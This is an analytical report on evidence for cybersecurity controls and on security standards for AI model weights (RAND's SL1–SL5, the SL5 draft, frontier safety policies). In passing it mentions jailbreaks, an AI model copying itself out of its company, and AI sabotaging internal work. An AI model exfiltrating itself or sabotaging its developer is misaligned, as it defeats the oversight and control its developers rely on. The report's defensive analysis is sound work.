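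*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which sells the service. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and confirmed which ones attackers had entered. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what small share of the total these cases made up, and scaled them up.

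| | Confirmed compromises | Estimated total | Share of all such accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With multi-factor authentication | 1,525 | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without it | 15,195 | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%.

That estimate depends heavily on the scaling. The researchers multiplied the confirmed cases by about 39 for protected accounts and by about 466 for unprotected ones. With the same multiplier for both, the estimated reduction would have been about 91%, which is still large but implies that roughly twelve times as many attacks get past the control.

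The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of multi-factor authentication. Each customer's administrator decides who must use it, and an administrator who requires it probably handles other parts of security well too, which may explain some of the difference.

A smaller part of the study avoids the problem of comparing careful customers with careless ones, because every attacker in it had already got past the password. It covers 7,861 accounts with multi-factor authentication where attackers had definitely tried a leaked password. The extra check stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's phone app just under 1%.

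Meyer and colleagues did not sort the attackers by skill, and mass attacks probably make up most of their data, so their 98.6% is compatible with Google's 76% for text messages against targeted attackers. The clinic's assumed 80% reduction in successful break-ins looks cautious for a gang trying stolen passwords in bulk and about right for one that chose the clinic deliberately and faces text-message codes. Neither study applies to a gang that enters through a software flaw and bypasses the login page.

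### A randomised trial of phishing training

Many organisations also try to teach their staff to recognise phishing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested such training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital system divided the staff at random into five groups of about 3,950 and sent every employee a simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page, of a different kind in each of four groups, or an error message if they were in the control group.

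The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Click rates varied far more between emails, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once.

An attacker usually needs just one person to click. Suppose a phishing email fools 10% of untrained people and 8.3% of trained ones. If it goes to ten people who decide independently, training lowers the chance of at least one click from 65% to 58%. If it goes to a hundred, the chance is above 99.9% with or without training.

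Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Staff who had finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than others who were assigned one. Completion was not random, though, so more careful people may have been more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who finished a plain page of text showed no such benefit.

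The hospital also required a general security course every year. Staff who had just taken it clicked about as often as staff who were overdue for it. The hospital did not randomise the course dates, but they depend largely on when each employee joined, so the comparison is a reasonable natural experiment.

The trial covered one employer and mostly one company's training materials, and it counted clicks, not stolen passwords or infected computers. Its great advantage is its control group. Earlier workplace studies without one reported that click rates fell over time, but an employer could get that result by sending less convincing emails later. Ho and colleagues also cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation in which trained people did worse than untrained ones. An employer with a limited budget would probably gain more from security keys than from training, because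 the keys still work when the employee doesn't notice anything wrong.

### Certificates and insurance claims

Randomising a firm's whole security programme is much harder, so officials and security companies compare the insurance claims of firms that have certain protections with those of firms without them.

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations with five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection and prompt updates. According to the *Cyber Essentials brochure* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the designers assumed that attacks would come from the internet and use publicly known tools, which corresponds roughly to the lowest two of the Pentagon's six tiers. The designers rejected other suggested controls partly because each addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive to join.

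The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that in 2024 the cybersecurity minister announced that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it, and concluded that the scheme "is working". CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) quotes an earlier official figure, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified holders of the same policy. The 80% figure comes from the better comparison, because firms with different policies can differ in what they can claim for.

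But few firms are certified, and those that seek a certificate may well have been more careful to begin with. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held one in February 2024.

Suppose certification has no effect. Careful firms have a 1% chance of a claim each year and careless ones have 10%. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 5% of the others are, certified firms make claims at a rate of 1.9% and the others at about 9.6%, so the certified firms' rate is about 80% lower. Firms must differ greatly to produce the whole gap this way, so the example doesn't show that the effect of certification is imaginary.

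Certification probably accounts for some of the gap, but claims data alone cannot show how much. An insurer could find out by offering free certification to a randomly chosen half of its customers and comparing the two halves' claims a few years later.

Figures from security companies need even more caution. *ROI の定量化*, an article by Adam for the security company Sophos, reports that claims from customers of managed detection services, in which outside specialists watch a network for intruders, were on average 97.5% lower than claims from organisations with only protective software on their computers. Sophos commissioned the research and sells such a service. Firms that pay for constant monitoring also tend to differ in size, budget and staff from those that don't.

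### Which flaws to repair first

Software makers and researchers disclose more flaws than any organisation can fix at once, so security teams have to rank them. Each published flaw gets a public identifier, called a CVE.

The most familiar ranking is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 but doesn't estimate the chance that anyone will exploit it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates, every day, the probability that attackers will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. It draws on descriptions of flaws, their age and reports of attacks.

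Teams can also consult lists of flaws that attackers have already used, such as those kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the security company VulnCheck. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports 1,513 flaws on CISA's list and 4,599 on VulnCheck's. Both lists are based on evidence of real attacks, but they don't rank the flaws, and a flaw is added only after an attacker has used it on someone or been caught trying.

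*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) describes two ways to judge a ranking. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a team would have selected, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared CVSS and EPSS on both. They reconstructed each flaw's scores from 30 days after its publication, selected the top 5% under each system, and counted how many of those flaws CISA added to its list in the following 180 days.

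| | Flaws published March–December 2025 | Flaws published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the comparison | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Picks for each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Hits expected from random picks | 2 | 0.6 |
| CVSS hits (possible range, given ties) | 5 (3 to 9) | 4 (1 to 5) |
| EPSS hits | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

For the 2025 flaws, EPSS had a coverage of 40% and CVSS 12.5%. Efficiency was low for both, as a team would have had to examine about 120 flaws per hit with EPSS and about 384 with CVSS. In early 2026, CVSS had one more hit than EPSS, but there were only 11 flaws to find, so this is very weak evidence that CVSS performed better.

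The ranges in the table come from ties. CVSS scores have one decimal place, so only 101 are possible, and 3,743 of the 2025 flaws scored 9.8. These tied flaws had to fill 1,678 of the 1,919 CVSS places, but their scores gave no basis for choosing among them. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the flaws published first, but a different rule could have produced anywhere from three to nine hits. EPSS would have come out ahead in 2025 under any of these rules, but in 2026 a different rule could have reversed the order.

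Thirty days is a long wait because CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 flaws by then, leaving 40 to predict. When the researchers repeated the test seven days after publication, EPSS found 23 of 60 and CVSS found 14. EPSS scores can also change quickly. The probability for one flaw from December 2025 rose from 3.5% after a week to 63.8% after a month, and CISA listed it in March.

EPSS is more useful for ranking flaws than for warning of attacks. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of the flaws it studied on CISA's list had scored above 0.5 before CISA listed them. Another 22.4% had no score before then. A team that acted only when the EPSS score showed a better than 50% chance of attack would have missed most of them.

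The number of flaws to rank has grown sharply. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws for the year by November 13, 2026, and another count gives about 48,000 for all of 2025. Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that, according to VulnCheck, researchers used AI to find most of the new flaws. Attackers had exploited 1,363 flaws, or about 1.4%, a share VulnCheck describes as stable.

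When the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, about twice as many flaws are exploited. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) likewise reports that Google saw exploitations grow by almost 100%. A team that can repair only as many flaws as last year has therefore fallen behind, even though nearly 99% of the new flaws have not led to a known attack.

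The 1.4% figure is a useful rough guide, but a poor measure of whether the danger is rising. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because the published count is growing partly because more organisations can now issue identifiers. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, adds that some of these organisations have been clearing backlogs.

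Lists of exploited flaws can also come too late, since 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes a case relevant to the clinic. VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, a free medical-records program that an estimated 100,000 providers use. Attackers began exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours after the flaws received identifiers on November 8, 2026. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws over the next 23 days, but by December 4 CISA had listed none of the eight. A clinic that repaired only the flaws on CISA's list would have left all eight open, though VulnCheck sells this kind of intelligence and benefits from pointing out gaps in the free list. The case also suggests that some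 of the "misses" in the comparison of CVSS and EPSS were flaws that attackers did use.

CISA no longer relies on a single score. KIberblick describes a directive of June 2026 that requires US federal agencies to ask whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, and whether it would give partial or total control. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Asking about internet exposure is a sensible addition, because neither CVSS severity nor EPSS accounts for where an organisation has put the software.

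### The attackers missing from the data

Nearly all of this evidence concerns common attacks. Google's 214 targeted accounts come closest to the top of the scale, but the published results don't identify the attackers. To be 95% confident that a control stops at least 99% of a given kind of attack, a researcher would need to see it stop about 300 in a row. Hardly any public data exist on attacks by the most capable states, and they fall short of 300 attacks against any one control.

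The missing cases also make controls look stronger than they are, especially against better attackers, whose successes are more likely to go uncounted. Microsoft's reviewers could count a break-in only if it left traces in the logs, and an insurer hears about a theft only if the victim notices it. CVSS, EPSS and CISA's list all leave out the unpublished flaws that stronger attackers find for themselves.

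A control's results against ordinary criminals are therefore best treated as an upper limit on how well it would work against a state. Text-message codes stopped all bots, 96% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks, and nothing in the data suggests that the decline ends there. The clinic can justify multi-factor authentication with measurements, but to justify its isolated network it would have to rely on experts' estimates of what state attackers can do.

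## Security levels for AI model weights since 2023

Companies that build frontier models have to protect them from states, but there is almost no public data on which controls stop a state. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) therefore drew on expert opinion. RAND, an American research organisation, had published an interim version in 2023. The report's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, give developers and governments a common way to describe how well a company guards its models.

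### A file that nobody can take back

OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. That spending produced the models' weights. RAND estimates that anyone who stole such weights could run the model for less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need the architecture (the structure of the network), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

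Nobody can recall a copied set of weights, whereas the police may recover stolen plutonium. A thief would also escape the developer's monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights themselves, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version.

The size of frontier model weights helps defenders, because a slow outgoing connection gives them time to notice a theft. The weights take up terabytes, and one terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second but about three months at one megabit per second. A one-megabit connection still carries roughly 20,000 words a second, which is enough for a research team but far too little for a service with millions of customers.

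RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, not sabotage or misuse through an ordinary customer account. They don't apply to models whose developers publish the weights, since anyone can already get a copy.

### From attackers to security measures

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. With their help, it sorted attacks into five operational capacity classes, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Each class includes all the capabilities of the one below it. The classes describe operations rather than countries, so a leading state's standard operations, of which it can run more than 100 a year, are OC4, while its few top-priority operations are OC5.

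The researchers then listed attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They included a method if they found a successful real-world use, if most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public uses. The list has 38 vectors in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, non-trivial access to data or networks, unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (working through people).

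The experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. In an invented example, planting a hidden device in a building scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Regular searches for such devices then start at SL3 and continue at SL4 and SL5, because each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

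This rule is cautious because a score of 2 adds a measure just as a 5 does. It does not account for the measure's cost or how much harm the model could do, so a company can use it to find out what it would need to stop a given attacker, but not to decide whether to try. RAND revised the lists with the experts rather than applying the rule mechanically, adding, for example, overlapping layers of defence.

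Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. A state can try more than once, so its overall chance of success is higher than the score suggests. Because the scores assume such weak protection, they show which attacks a company must prepare for, but not whether the listed measures would stop them. The scheme relies on the experts' judgment for that.

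A score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of the attack. An armed attack on a data centre might score low because no state thinks the weights are worth a raid. If models become more valuable, that score could rise even if attackers' skills stay the same.

### The five levels

| Level | Operations it should stop | Typical measures, in addition to those of lower levels |
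|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access controls, multi-factor authentication, regular software updates, commercial security products |
| SL2 | OC2: most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; security keys for sensitive access; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; approval by several people; an insider threat programme; elite outside testers |
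| SL4 | OC4: most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; occasional integrity tests of staff; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | OC5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |

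RAND describes SL5, the highest level, more cautiously than the others. It says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system.

SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 includes measures against both employees and criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment. This handles fairly well the difficulty of ranking insiders on a single scale of strength. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service is still a harder case because they have a state's money and planning behind them.

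At SL4, a company stops relying on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware wherever their failure would expose the weights. Confidential computing, for example, uses hardware to protect data while a chip processes it, even from whoever controls the rest of the machine. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. An attacker with a 50% chance of beating each layer would get through all of them 25% of the time at SL3, 6% at SL4 and 0.4% at SL5. With an 80% chance per layer, the figures are 64%, 41% and 17%. In practice, layers are rarely so independent, since one bribed administrator may be able to let an attacker through several.

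Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. A company could meet every SL4 requirement for its network and still have its weights stolen because it forgot about a copy on a less secure server.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on physical break-ins, supply chains, human intelligence and side-channel attacks, in which a spy reads secrets from a machine's power use or radio emissions.

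Eight of the 38 attack vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals and disgruntled employees can ignore these eight, and RAND suggests that many companies may not have considered them.

The experts largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the basic idea of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others called reducing access that far unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued over whether limits on outgoing data were useful, and whether a company could impose them without harming legitimate use.

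The experts agreed more on which measures to include than on which matter most. That is a serious gap for a company that can't afford every measure and wants to know which to buy first.

RAND gives reasons to think the scores may underestimate strong attackers. Skilled intruders usually stay undetected for years, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The price of an attack can also be misleading, because reuse lowers the cost per operation. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that uses it in 50 operations spends only $10,000 on each. The 1996 table of key lengths could rank attackers by budget because breaking each key takes new computing work, whereas a state can reuse a browser flaw.

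### Why SL5 was out of reach

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. SL5 therefore requires keeping weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies used to serve customers.

Protecting those copies was still an unsolved problem. RAND recommended developing a device that would hold the weights, take in questions and send out answers. It would work like the sealed modules that banks use for cryptographic keys, which let other machines use a key without reading it. *AI Security Priorities*, written two years later, still treats such hardware as something to develop.

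RAND left out measures that would need new research or might prove impossible, so the remaining obstacles were mostly engineering, time and organisation. It expected that some of the work would take years and that companies would need help from national security agencies. The 1985 table for military computers had similar gaps where no technology was judged good enough.

### Protecting ideas as well as files

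In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. A rival who can't copy the weights may still want these. The paper reports that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of insights could do the same work with an eighth of the computing power.

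The study defines five insight security levels against the same five attacker classes and lists 44 attack vectors. Limits on outgoing data hardly help protect insights, because an insight may fit into a sentence, while weights fill terabytes. Participants rated human intelligence and weaknesses in a company's own staffing and procedures as highly feasible routes for every attacker class, even amateurs. An employee can accidentally give away a method in a conference talk. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary.

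The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. Suppose 300 researchers know all three parts of a new training method. If the company splits them into three teams of 100 that each know one part, a spy has to recruit three people instead of one. But no researcher can then see that a change to one part would improve another.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments progressively stricter from the second level to the fifth. The first two levels are close to good industry practice and impose little burden. The third adds formal classification of information, an insider threat programme and separate network segments. The top two may require shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these two levels to disrupt work more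 than the equivalent levels for weights, because the restrictions apply to everyday conversation as well as access to a file.

A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for weights and SL2 for insights. But anyone who obtains the weights may also learn some of the methods used to create them, so protecting insights also requires securing the weights adequately.

### A standard for the top level

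In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, issued a first draft of a standard for the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, and who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. Engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators contributed to the work.

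The draft largely avoids the problem of online customers by concentrating on models that a company uses itself. Its main case is a developer close to automating AI research, which would earn more and more of a model's value from internal work. Such a company can put its research on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves" under strict rules:

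- Each enclave is in a single building, and a physical limit restricts how much data can leave it. Larger transfers travel on encrypted storage devices.
- Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave. Nobody may write and run code there interactively.
- AI chips must protect the model even if an attacker controls the computer around them.
- The rooms have radio shielding, double-door entrances and no wireless devices. They have no windows unless safety codes require them.
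- Two people with the highest of five levels of staff vetting must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

Researchers may still test new code more freely on the wider isolated network, in confined environments outside the enclaves.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as additions to ten families of controls in the NIST catalogue. An SL5 system would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. Later versions of the draft will map those controls. The draft begins with facilities, hardware and staff because they take longest to prepare. For example, a company can't quickly shield a finished building, and chip makers need years to add security features. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

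Current products do not meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and commercial chip makers don't plan for physical attacks. The draft also does not settle whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect text or code that an attacker has written to corrupt a model.

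Another open question is whether encryption can protect long-distance links against a state. If it can't, all large transfers between enclaves will have to be delivered physically, which could rule out training one model across several distant data centres. The first draft has no specific measures against an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company, although many of the barriers against spies would also block the model.

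According to MATS, an AI safety research programme, the team is now building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

### What attackers have taken so far

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run and limits outgoing data, but it enforces the limit in its network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. This is one commentator's estimate, and companies publish only part of what an outsider would need to check it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach SL5, and predicts that AI research will be automated before companies reach that level unless they change course.

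In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release, through a contractor's access. They could use the model, which is different from having a copy of its weights. The month before, a configuration mistake had revealed information about the model early. Neither incident required a state's abilities, and both are closer to the lapses that SL2 is meant to prevent than to an OC5 attack. They suggest that a company's overall security level is a poor guide to its weakest point.

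The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, and those of a Mistral model leaked in January 2024. According to RAND, at least one of the two, and perhaps both, ranked among the world's best models at the time. In both cases, the source was apparently someone outside the company with legitimate access to a copy.

According to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, no confirmed theft of weights was known as of December 2025. The closest later case occurred at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October 2026, intruders used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts. Later that month, attackers used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own program there, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data,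 billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes Fireworks AI as saying that the intrusion affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, says that unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers were affected. It describes the attackers as criminals seeking access credentials to resell, so the weights may have been incidental. Neither report indicates that a frontier developer lost a model, but the case shows that ordinary criminals can reach weights through a supplier's supplier.

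No frontier developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights since the international report. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a developer may not notice that its weights were copied, and a state that had stolen a model would have strong reasons to keep its use secret.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, they ask the model large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies warned in September 2026 that six companies based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Distillation is one of RAND's 38 attack vectors, but securing the weights does little to prevent it while outsiders can still question the model. The SL5 draft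 avoids most of this risk because an internal model has no outside customers.

### Is the top level worth its cost?

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wants the United States to begin a national effort to reach SL5, partly because of the threat from states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also expects AI models themselves to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous.

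The case for starting early depends mainly on building time. Suppose a secure data centre takes three years to build. A company that starts in 2026 can use it in 2029, while one that waits until 2028 for proof of need will be exposed until 2031. The early starter may pay for a level of security it never needs, but it will have the option to use it. The SL5 Task Force does not ask companies to work under full SL5 rules today.

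The biggest burden of SL4 and SL5 security may be its effect on how people work, rather than the expense of building it. The SL4 and SL5 measures that RAND's experts found most controversial were the ones they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. At SL5 a company puts security well ahead of availability, so an engineer isn't allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. A developer that accepts such rules while its competitors don't could fall behind.

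Theft can also erase a developer's lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is 12 months ahead of a rival and that strict security would slow its research by 10%, or 1.2 months a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, strict security would be worth the delay if it lowered the yearly chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points. With a 30% slowdown, the reduction would have to exceed 30 points. This calculation counts only the company's lead, so any harm a thief could do to other people strengthens the case for security. But nobody has the data to say whether the reduction would be 3 points or 30, so advocates and sceptics can each assume the figure that supports their view.

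A harder objection is that, as some experts think, no system can withstand a top state. If they are right, SL5 would still stop weaker states and force the strongest to use one of their few top-priority operations. How useful this is depends on the purpose. Keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists and most governments would be a large benefit even if one state got through, but SL5 would help much less if the purpose is to stay ahead of that state.

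A company could reduce the cost by protecting only some of its models at the higher levels, much as the Pentagon's task force proposed to protect 20 aircraft rather than the whole fleet. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with riskier internal models, including versions without safeguards, and protecting them at least against OC4 attackers. The company could then see how the rules work in practice before extending them, and the commentary advises surveying staff about the burden. Some of these models have few users, so restricting them would cause little disruption. Others do part of the company's own AI research, and the strictest rules would slow down the work the company most wants to speed up.

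## AI company policies that tie safeguards to capability since 2023

A developer that gives only its riskiest models the strongest protection needs a way to identify them. Anthropic published a policy for this in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The policies are voluntary and sort models by capability. This is much harder than sorting plutonium by weight, and Anthropic has revised its policy eight times.

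### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

These policies consist of if-then commitments. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches a set level of that ability, called a capability threshold, the company must strengthen the model's safeguards before releasing it or, in some cases, before developing it further. In a post about the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes this design as a way to prepare for risks that did not exist when it wrote the first version. A company can promise strong safeguards early and put them in place only when a model reaches the threshold.

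Testers infer a model's abilities from how it performs on particular tasks, so they may underestimate those abilities if they don't try as hard as an attacker would. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers.

A model can also improve between tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore includes "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical threshold. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and scores rise by 10 points between tests, the alert should be at 70 or lower. With an alert at 75, a model that scores 74 could pass 80 before the next test. If scores rise by 20 points between tests, the alert should be at 60 or lower. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold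 safety margin in the scale of training, but the company dropped this requirement in 2024 because its tests could not support such a precise figure.

### Protecting use and protecting weights

People can misuse a model through an ordinary account or a stolen copy, and companies guard against each separately. Anthropic published plans for both in October 2024. To limit misuse through accounts, it would screen requests and answers with separate AI models called classifiers, run slower checks afterwards, and quickly fix any new "jailbreak", a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. To protect the model's weights from theft, it would require several people to approve access, allow only approved programs on staff computers, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

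OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. The safeguards that OpenAI requires at High depend on the ability:

| Ability | High threshold | Stronger security for weights | Safeguards on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Yes | Against misuse, before outside release |
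| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws automatically | Yes | Against misuse, before outside release; against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend), before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would | Yes | None listed |

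OpenAI requires stronger security in all three cases, which makes sense because someone who steals a model can bypass any safeguards on its use. But security and safeguards on use are not equally useful against every threat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups among a model's millions of users want to build a biological weapon and can't do it without help. A universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any request and which anyone can copy, would help all 20. A thief who shares the weights with one group would help only that group. If the yearly chance is 10% for the jailbreak and 1% for the theft, jailbreaks would help an average of two groups a year and thefts would help 0.01. Halving the chance of a jailbreak would do 100 times as much good as preventing theft altogether.

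The opposite holds for a state that wants to speed up its own AI research. It needs only one copy of the weights, and stopping jailbreaks by millions of other people does not keep the state from getting one.

### From lists of controls to outcomes

Anthropic's first policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), similar to laboratory biosafety levels. It described the safeguards for ASL-2 and the stricter ones for ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such capable models would need. The company also promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included that promise.

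In October 2024 Anthropic replaced much of the detail in its policy with a description of what ASL-3 safeguards had to achieve, and let staff choose how to achieve it. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance and required staff to show that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Anthropic had found that particular methods went out of date and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. However, outcomes are harder for outsiders to check than a list of controls.

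Other rules became looser at the same time. The maximum interval between full rounds of testing rose from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, which had triggered stronger safeguards, now triggered only further checks. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, because dangerous abilities don't naturally develop in distinct levels.

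### The insiders left out of ASL-3

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The old version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, a change Anthropic called a minor revision. RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, covers insiders as well as criminal gangs.

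Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the company's reasoning in its changelog. The biological threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause that than theft of the weights. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The other threat is an AI system that sabotages work inside the company, which generally doesn't require theft.

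This argument works in the example of the 20 would-be attackers if the thief shares the weights with only one group. But thieves can publish what they steal, and LLaMA's leaked weights ended up online. With a 1% chance of publication each year, published weights would help an average of 0.2 groups a year, 20 times as many as a private theft. Anthropic can also fix a jailbreak but can't recall published weights. If it fixed jailbreaks so quickly that only two of the 20 groups could use one, jailbreaks would also help 0.2 groups a year. The case for leaving out insiders therefore gets weaker as Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks get better.

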